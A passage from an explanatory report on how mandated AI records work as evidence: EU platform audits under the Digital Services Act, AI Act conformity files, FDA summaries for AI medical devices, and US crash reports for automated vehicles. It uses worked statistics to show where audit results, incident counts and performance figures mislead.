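Colorado tried to extend impact assessments to private companies. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required them for high-risk systems. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026.

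The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so Colorado's original mandate produced no assessments. Companies will instead have to give consumers certain notices and keep documentation when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). In mid-2026 LawFuel reported that a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

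### How the EU audits online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it much clearer who must report. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes their names. There were 25 in 2025. When the accounting firm KPMG reviewed that year's audits, it could name the two services, Temu and XNXX, that had not published an audit by December.

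The Act covers the recommender systems that choose which posts and videos people see, although AI is not its main subject. Every year the largest services must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also hire an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. The audit reports are public, and the European Commission wanted them to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny".

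The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each legal duty. The conclusion is "positive" if the service complied, "negative" if it didn't, and "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the company used. Auditors need a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a service that fails one duty gets the same overall result as one that fails dozens.

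The company's benchmarks are important because the Act often uses words where a threshold would use numbers. For instance, platforms have to handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Auditors start from the company's own definitions of these words. An early draft of the rules gave auditors more room to apply their own criteria, but the Commission changed it after audit firms and platforms objected, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*.

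*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's report on Facebook mostly used the wording of the law as its audit criteria, adding Facebook's definitions where they existed. EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, had agreed that EY would not give legal interpretations. A company with a lenient definition can therefore get the same positive conclusion as a company with a strict one.

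The definitions are still some of the most useful information in the reports. Facebook defines "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It considers seven violations in a year "frequent" and responds with a 24-hour block, which Holznagel thinks is surprisingly lenient. A regulator that wanted to replace "frequently" with a number could compare the figures that different platforms use. This would show current practice, but not how much illegal content a limit of three violations would prevent compared with a limit of seven.

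### Different tests for the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four first-round audits, published in late 2024, on three duties that were the same for all four platforms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Auditors checked that the settings existed and were easy to find | Auditors could not get enough evidence about every change to the system during the year |
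| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Auditors wrote that the platform identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Auditors accepted the age that users had stated | Auditors left age detection unexamined, citing a Commission investigation |
| Don't target ads using sensitive personal data | Auditors found that advertisers could choose only from permitted criteria | Auditors pointed to a contract that made the data controller responsible | Auditors tested whether the platform blocked ads containing banned keywords |

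Auditors can reach a positive conclusion by checking only that a setting exists, which is much easier than checking that it works. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A regulator who ranked platforms by their negative conclusions could therefore penalize those with the most candid auditors. But the study covers only four reports, and the researchers saw only the public versions, so confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

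Platforms' own descriptions of their algorithms can be unreliable. Solarova and colleagues cite research on accounts that had never commented on a TikTok video. TikTok said it showed them 34% of their videos because they had commented on similar ones. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users, including minors, and record what the platform shows them. However, Holznagel found that the big accounting firms declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

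### What a sample of 25 can show

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, examined how platforms and their auditors chose samples. EY typically checked 25 items if there were more than 250 to choose from. If all 25 are fine, the formula from the hospital example gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

(1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.11

A platform could mishandle 11% of its complaints and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing this check without an error. When EY found a problem in such a sample, it tested at least 15 more items, for a total of at least 40. One failure in 40 also puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 11%. This may be good enough to confirm that a company follows a routine procedure, but on a platform that handled a million complaints a year, an 11% error rate would mean 110,000 mistakes.

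KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less about their sampling than EY. KPMG's reports described random samples that grew with the level of risk. Deloitte's mentioned mathematical models for setting sample sizes but did not identify the models. The platforms' own risk assessments were even vaguer, and Sekwenz and colleagues marked the sampling method as unclear for 10 of the 15 companies and services in their comparison.

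Snapchat's reporting was the most precise. The company takes random samples every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules or the law, with a margin of error of five percentage points. YouTube calculates a similar rate but doesn't give the sample size. These figures are more useful for setting a threshold than most of the mandated data, because they relate failures to a total. However, each company counts violations of its own rules, so a platform that banned more kinds of content could have a higher rate without being more harmful.

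### Gaps where regulators suspect a problem

Auditors often gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY skipped for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this argument in the Act and points out that an audit should be especially valuable where a regulator suspects a violation.

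*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the systemic risk conclusions of all 19 first-round audits. Most were positive, with or without comments. Auditors withheld conclusions on the main risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which were under investigation. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. Only X received negative conclusions. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the group's advice.

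X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation. It hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO, which belongs to the industry group, gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. X's results no longer included negative conclusions, but this did not show that X had become safer.

Even when auditors reached a conclusion, Albert found that they mainly checked procedures and paperwork. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. To fault a platform for not assessing a particular feature, an auditor would have had to decide what counts as critical. In at least three audits, the auditors instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to do an assessment, which left the companies to set the threshold.

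### Can anyone compare platforms or years?

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. On individual duties, negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%.

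KPMG, one of the auditors, describes this as a steady improvement. That may be right, but other changes could have had the same effect. Four services were new to the second round, and X had a new auditor. The positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

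The overall opinions are also hard to compare. KPMG reports that X had no negative conclusions on individual duties in the second round but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second. Its auditor had given one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so one criticism could count several times.

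Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that without clear standards, audit results depend on which firm does the audit and how it defines key terms. Results are easier to compare for narrow duties. For example, people who report illegal content are entitled to a prompt decision and information about how to challenge it, and auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on this duty. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the problem is common and start checking response times.

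The documents have also helped officials decide which risks to examine. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators have searched the documents for the most prominent and recurrent risks.

### Do assessments change decisions?

Supporters of impact assessments can reply that the assessments were mainly meant to make officials consider the risks while they can still change or cancel a project, not to build a dataset. Canada's process fits this aim because departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and a higher score brings more scrutiny.

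The evidence that assessments work this way is mixed. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review that isn't specifically about AI, cites several studies in which officials did the assessment after making the key decisions. Some health assessments never reached the decision-makers because they weren't finished in time. One study in the review suggests that starting early and using outside consultants helps officials understand the likely effects of a policy. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, and treats how an organization responds to the evidence as the most important question.

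Some online platforms seem to have changed their behaviour. KPMG found that several added user contact points or support for more languages partway through the audit year, and that negative conclusions about recommender systems disappeared in the second round. The audits may have prompted these changes, but the law itself or the threat of fines could also have done so. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' first and second risk assessments and found no meaningful progress in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

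In Canada, the public record would probably miss the clearest successes of impact assessments, which are the projects officials abandoned because of a first score. Departments have to publish the final version of an assessment before a system goes into use, so the public might never see the assessment for an abandoned project. Publishing the first versions as well, including those for cancelled projects, would show how often a score led a department to change its plans.

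## What conformity documents contain and who can see them

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to document far more than Canada's questionnaire covers, including how they tested a system and how often it was wrong. Each company will keep most of this material in its own technical file. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so researchers have no mandatory AI Act files to study yet. The nearest evidence comes from the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes of its decisions on medical devices that use AI.

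### From risk assessment to declaration

An AI system can count as high-risk either because it is part of a product that already has to meet EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes hiring, exams, credit scoring, policing and border control. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

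The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act in full. The provider must first identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then reduce them as far as is technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses these metrics and thresholds itself, but must do so before it sees the results.

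The technical file describes the system's design and training data and includes the test reports, the risk assessment, a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. The provider must keep the file for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies can fill in a simplified form instead, and a 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

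For most uses in Annex III, the provider then assesses its own system. It checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that the file shows the system complies, and that its development process matches the file. Nobody else has to repeat the tests. According to the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can require an outside assessor (a notified body). Their providers may still do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which often involves a notified body.

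Finally, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies with the law and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in an EU database.

### Who can see what

| Document | Main contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The provider, the system's purpose, and a short description of its data and logic | Anyone, for most Annex III uses |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement of compliance and a list of the standards applied | Anyone, for most Annex III uses |
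| Instructions for use | Accuracy levels and metrics, known limitations, and advice on human oversight | Buyers, and anyone for most Annex III uses |
| Technical file | Design, test reports, reasons for the metrics, and risk assessment | An authority that asks for it, and the notified body if there is one |
| Training and test data, source code | The material behind the file | An authority, with stricter conditions for source code |
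| Discarded tests and internal drafts | Whatever the provider doesn't have to put in the file | Normally nobody outside the company |

The public information has gaps. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a closed section of the database, and systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national registers. AI in medical devices and other regulated products doesn't have to appear in this database. The instructions for use should give a system's accuracy, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to include the number of cases in the test.

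Providers generally hand over their technical files only when an authority requests them, so no regulator will automatically build up a collection. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also get access, but under the amendment they have to go through the market surveillance authority. If a provider assessed its own system, it is quite possible that no outsider will ever read the file.

A regulator could still assemble a dataset, for example by searching the database for every hiring tool on sale and requesting all the files. New York's regulators have no comparable list. Under the Act, it is also harder to avoid a duty by giving an AI score slightly less weight. Annex III systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if they profile people, as tools that score job applicants do.

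Providers that use the exemption must still register, so outsiders will be able to see who has claimed it. The European Union removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry, so outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the claim is right, although an authority can ask for the full assessment. A provider that thinks its product falls outside Annex III altogether does not register, which leaves some room for null compliance.

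### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The EU amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The delay covers the rules that define a high-risk system, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and users. The articles on conformity assessment, declarations and registration have formally applied since August 2026, but they apply to almost nothing in practice until a system can legally count as high-risk. Other parts of the Act are in force, including duties for providers of general-purpose models, transparency rules for some AI-generated content, and bans on certain practices. A ban on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their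 consent took effect on December 2, 2026.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels has only bought time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For anyone hoping to learn from the conformity files, the problem is that the first mandatory ones for Annex III uses will arrive 16 months later than planned.

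Many systems may never need conformity documents. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, the rules will apply to it only if the provider later makes a significant change to its design, and until then the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The files that exist will therefore overrepresent new and redesigned products, and an outsider who finds no entry for a system may not know whether it is old, exempt or illegal.

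### Two complete files that nobody can compare

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the right level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A single figure would be hard to set in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but without one, a regulator may be unable to tell which of two similar products is better, even if both are fully documented.

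In a hypothetical example, two companies each test a program that helps a benefits office find ineligible claims. Each test uses 10,000 claims, 200 of which are ineligible.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims found, out of 200 | 50 | 160 |
| Eligible claims wrongly flagged, out of 9,800 | 350 | 980 |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 95% | 90% |
| Share classified correctly if half the test claims were ineligible | 61% | 85% |

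The maker of program A reports that it is 95% accurate, and the maker of program B reports that it finds 80% of ineligible claims. Both figures are true and could go into a complete file. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate on the same claims, so the 95% figure doesn't show that program A is better than program B.

Requiring both companies to report accuracy wouldn't be enough, as the last two rows show. Program A is more accurate when 2% of the test claims are ineligible, and program B is more accurate when half of them are, although neither program has changed. To set a minimum, a regulator would have to specify the mix of cases as well as the metric, and decide how many wrongly flagged claimants to accept for each ineligible claim found.

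Robustness has the same problem. The maker of program A might test it on forms with spelling mistakes, while the maker of program B uses forms with a tenth of the answers removed. Both could report that performance barely fell.

A file can easily be complete without being comparable to another. The checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. Both companies could answer yes. An authority could still decide from program A's file that finding a quarter of ineligible claims isn't good enough. But that decision would cover only one product, and other providers would learn little from it unless the authority published its reasoning.

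### Will standards supply a common measure?

Supporters of the Act can reply that it was meant to leave the measures to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

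So far only one of these standards is in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To save time, they decided to skip the final vote on any draft that national members had already supported in consultation. They would then hold comments from that consultation for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

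The one finished standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it is not specific to any sector. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, but the accuracy requirement is in Article 15. The makers of programs A and B could both follow the standard and still report different things.

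The same committee is developing 35 more standards, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The most relevant here is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Its scope, published in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers "high-level horizontal requirements" (the same text applies to every kind of AI system) and a method for adapting them to particular sectors or uses.

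Such a standard could do a lot of good by defining terms, requiring providers to report sample sizes and margins of error, and giving them a shared procedure for choosing a metric. The maker of program A might then have to disclose that the program misses three-quarters of ineligible claims. But a standard that has to suit benefits offices, schools and border posts is unlikely to specify one test set or one minimum detection rate for any of them. Its scope suggests that providers will choose metrics in a similar way but may still choose different ones.

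The final text could be more specific, but this is hard for outsiders to tell. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that drafts are confidential while the committee works on them. The public can comment during a formal consultation. The Serbian standards body ISS closed comments on one version of the accuracy draft in January 2026, and DIN lists another version dated January 2027. The standard may therefore arrive only shortly before the December 2027 deadline, or after it.

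Sector-specific standards could come closer to a common measure. The amendment directs the Commission to request documents that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. But the amendment also made the files less uniform. The Commission had been due to adopt a binding template for the plans providers use to monitor their systems after sale. It will now publish a voluntary template by September 2027. The European Union says this change will give providers more flexibility.

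### What summaries of medical devices leave out

Medical device regulation is much more mature than the AI Act. FDA staff review most AI devices before they go on sale, and the agency publishes summaries meant to explain the evidence behind its decisions. If pre-market documents naturally accumulated into comparable evidence, that evidence should be visible in this field.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues examined the summaries for all 691 AI devices on the FDA's list that the agency cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology.

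| Missing from the summary | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Number of study sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| Demographics of the patients | 660 | 95.5% |

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people, with a range of five to 374,160. Even 300 can be too few to tell whether a device meets a minimum detection rate. If 30 of the 300 have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 74% to 97%, so the true rate could be above or below a minimum of 85%.

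The summaries also differ in which performance measures they report. Only 24% gave sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly identifies, and 22% gave specificity, the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears. Overall accuracy appeared in 5%. Some of this variety is reasonable, since a program that sharpens scans doesn't diagnose anything. But a researcher comparing diagnostic devices by sensitivity would have to leave out many products whose summaries omit it. Only three summaries reported outcomes for patients, such as survival.

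Reporting has become more complete in some ways and less complete in others. Among devices that the FDA cleared from 2021 on, 19% had a summary that included a check for differences between demographic groups, compared with 3% of earlier devices. Over the same period, the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 37% to 13%.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can omit data that the manufacturer gave the FDA, so their study shows only what outsiders can learn. The FDA could have enough confidential data to set a limit for some kinds of device, though outsiders would struggle to check it.

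A later study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), went beyond the summaries and looked for clinical trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 5, 2025. It could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect indicator. Only three trials focused on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

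These numbers are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, couldn't open some of those links, and didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. They describe the 34 trials as prospective, meaning planned before data collection, but their own table lists four as retrospective. Still, the overall conclusion would change only if they had missed hundreds of trials.

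### Why clearance by comparison doesn't lead to a limit

The way most devices reach the US market helps explain the thin evidence. Of the 691 devices Lin and colleagues studied, 668 went through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer picks a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". In general, the new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make it less safe or effective. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a new clinical trial.

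Comparing a new device with an existing one saves companies from repeating expensive trials after every small change, which is sensible for many products. But the comparison might show only that new scanner software is about as good as the old version. It doesn't establish how good either one is, or how good such a device ought to be.

Suppose the first program in a chain finds 90% of fractures, and the regulator accepts each new program if its detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth new program could then find only 80% and still be accepted. The FDA has no general two-point allowance, and new devices are often better than old ones, so the example shows only that a series of comparisons doesn't by itself keep the standard from falling. Both studies warn that weak evidence can pass down such a chain, because the predicate may never have had rigorous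 clinical testing either.

The chains also branch, so two fracture programs may have different predicates, be tested on different images and never be compared with each other. Lin and colleagues cite research which found that a third of the AI devices cleared under 510(k) descend from devices without AI. Nobody can trace an algorithm's error rate back to a predicate that had no algorithm. A regulator can therefore have hundreds of clearances and still not know where to set a minimum detection rate.

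The FDA has two other procedures. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, which requires evidence about the device itself. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, the strictest procedure. Of the 691 devices, only 20 went through De Novo review and only three through premarket approval.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want to replace this system with fixed stages of evidence. Developers would first test a device on existing data from diverse patients, then run a study with at least 500 participants around the time of clearance, and later a trial with at least 2,000 that measures patients' health. They defend the 500 partly by pointing out that most existing trials are smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. If a tenth of the 500 belonged to a minority group and a tenth of those had the disease, the study would measure how well the device detects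 the disease in that group using only five people.

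## What incident reporting captures and misses

Conformity files and device summaries describe how a product performed before it went on sale. Incident reports cover what goes wrong afterwards, so they come closer than other mandated records to measuring harm. But an authority usually receives a report only if somebody notices the event, connects it with the AI and decides that the law covers it. To turn reports into a rate of harm, a regulator needs to know how many events go unreported and how much people used the system.

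### From event to statistic

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files by mistake. The customer may blame a colleague, and then the developer never hears about it. If the developer does find out, its lawyers compare the event with the legal definition of an incident. If the answer is unclear, managers decide whether to file a report. The reporting form determines which details reach the authority. Officials may then ask questions, correct errors and publish some of what they learn. Finally, someone has to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use to get a rate.

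Say the agent does this 1,000 times a year (an invented figure, like the others in this example). The developer notices half of the deletions, 40% of those are serious enough to meet the legal definition, and it reports three-quarters of those. The authority then receives

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 150 reports

If better monitoring lets the developer notice 80% of the deletions, the authority receives 240 reports, 60% more than before, although the agent deletes files just as often. An official who looked only at the reports might penalize the developer for improving its monitoring.

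Poor detection and reluctance to report distort incident statistics more than a narrow legal definition does, because they leave out an unknown number of events. If the definition is clear and doesn't change, readers can at least tell which kinds of events it excludes.

The same problems make it hard to compare two systems. In another invented example, two companies run robotaxis:

| | Company A | Company B |
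|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 60 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 4 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Share of its crashes the company detects | 25% | 100% |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 8 | 5 |

Company A has three times as many reports as company B, but fewer per mile. However, company A detects only a quarter of its crashes, so it actually had 240, and its true crash rate is higher than company B's. A regulator with only the first row of the table couldn't rank the two companies, and adding the next two rows would lead it to rank them wrongly.

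### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving within set conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention the whole time. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if it switched off just before impact.

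NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current requirements.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle is towed away | Report within five days | No report |
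| More than $1,000 of property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The five-day reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the vehicle, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. The company has to report even if it hasn't verified the information. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. New York City's fines for a missing hiring audit are much smaller.

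NHTSA also names the companies that must report, so outsiders know whether the order applies to a particular company. There were 106 of them in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, in which the agency justified renewing the order.

### What changed in 2025

The current rules took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. They also had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and any crash in which a vehicle with Level 2 assistance was towed away. NHTSA explained that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often didn't start for several days. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion.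 It expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

These reasons make sense if the goal is to investigate crashes, but the changes make trends harder to follow. A company could file fewer reports in 2026 than in 2024 because its vehicles crashed less, or because its minor crashes no longer had to be reported. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing only the types of crashes that both versions cover, such as those with airbag deployments.

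Companies also used to have to send NHTSA a monthly report even if they had nothing new to disclose, so a missing report was itself a violation. Now a company that sends nothing may have had no reportable crashes or may have failed to report them. This is a milder form of the null compliance found in New York, since NHTSA at least knows which companies to ask.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized the new version of the program for not doing enough about underreporting. The group described the program as a way to identify risks and help develop performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA invited comments on the order again in March 2026 and received 14. Most supported keeping the order but proposed changes, and the agency left it unchanged.

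### Uneven detection and missing miles

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance. The lower Level 2 figure doesn't show that driver assistance is safer, because companies have to report minor crashes only for automated driving systems and are much more likely to find out about crashes involving those systems. Robotaxis usually have many sensors and send detailed data to their operators. Most cars with Level 2 assistance belong to private owners, and some can't transmit crash data. The manufacturer may then learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

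Carmakers also differ in how well they detect crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than others simply because it learns of more of them. The agency says users shouldn't assume the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA publishes the crash counts without adjusting them for exposure. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the version, an outsider can't tell whether a software update was followed by fewer crashes.

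NHTSA can still use the reports for their main purpose, finding possible safety defects. If three reports describe the same model failing to stop for a school bus, officials can open an investigation without knowing how many miles the model has driven. They would need that mileage to decide how many crashes to allow per million miles.

### How researchers added the miles

The federal crash data lack mileage, but researchers could get it from Waymo's own records. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers. The human rates came from police crash reports and state mileage figures, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. Waymo, which presents the study as its own research,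 says its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks.

The method has two steps:

expected human crashes = human crashes per mile × Waymo's miles

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ expected human crashes)

Waymo has since extended the comparison through June 2026, by which time its vehicles had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The first two columns below show the reductions Waymo reports, and the other figures are calculated from them.

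| | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 78 |

Waymo produced this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. But anyone can check its crash numbers against the federal reports, and hiding crashes could bring large fines. The human benchmarks are more open to dispute because human drivers often don't report small collisions to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even some light bumps. Waymo says that 45% of its reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, and that it can't yet compare those reliably with human crashes. Comparisons are more convincing for serious crashes because few of those go unreported to the police.

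Three serious crashes are also too few to give a precise rate. If such crashes happen at random, the true average for this many miles could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would mean a reduction of between 85% and 99%, before allowing for errors in the human benchmark. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths in 271 million miles could still have a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all US roads.

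Analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo compares them with human drivers on surface streets, so the results may not apply to country roads or freeways.

Robotaxi crash data are some of the best data any AI mandate has helped to produce, and a regulator could base a threshold on them. For instance, it could require that robotaxis have no more serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same area. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A new company would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it met this standard. For airbag crashes, which are more common, it would need only about two million miles without one. The regulator would also have to collect mileage from every company,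 because a company with poor results has little reason to publish its own.

### Why the method doesn't transfer to medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about certain malfunctions. The agency publishes the reports in a database, but researchers have had much less success with them than with the vehicle reports.

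In their study of 691 AI devices, Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. All involved the same 36 devices. Some of the other 655 may be very safe, but hospitals may rarely use others, or users may not notice or report their errors. For example, a scan can look ordinary when an AI program overlooks a tumour, and doctors who find the tumour a year later may not know that software contributed to the error.

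Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports about AI devices in a 2024 study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. The true share could therefore be from 25% to 60%, even if the researchers classified every other report correctly. Reports under the vehicle order avoid some of this uncertainty by recording whether the system was on, but that doesn't establish whether the system caused the crash.

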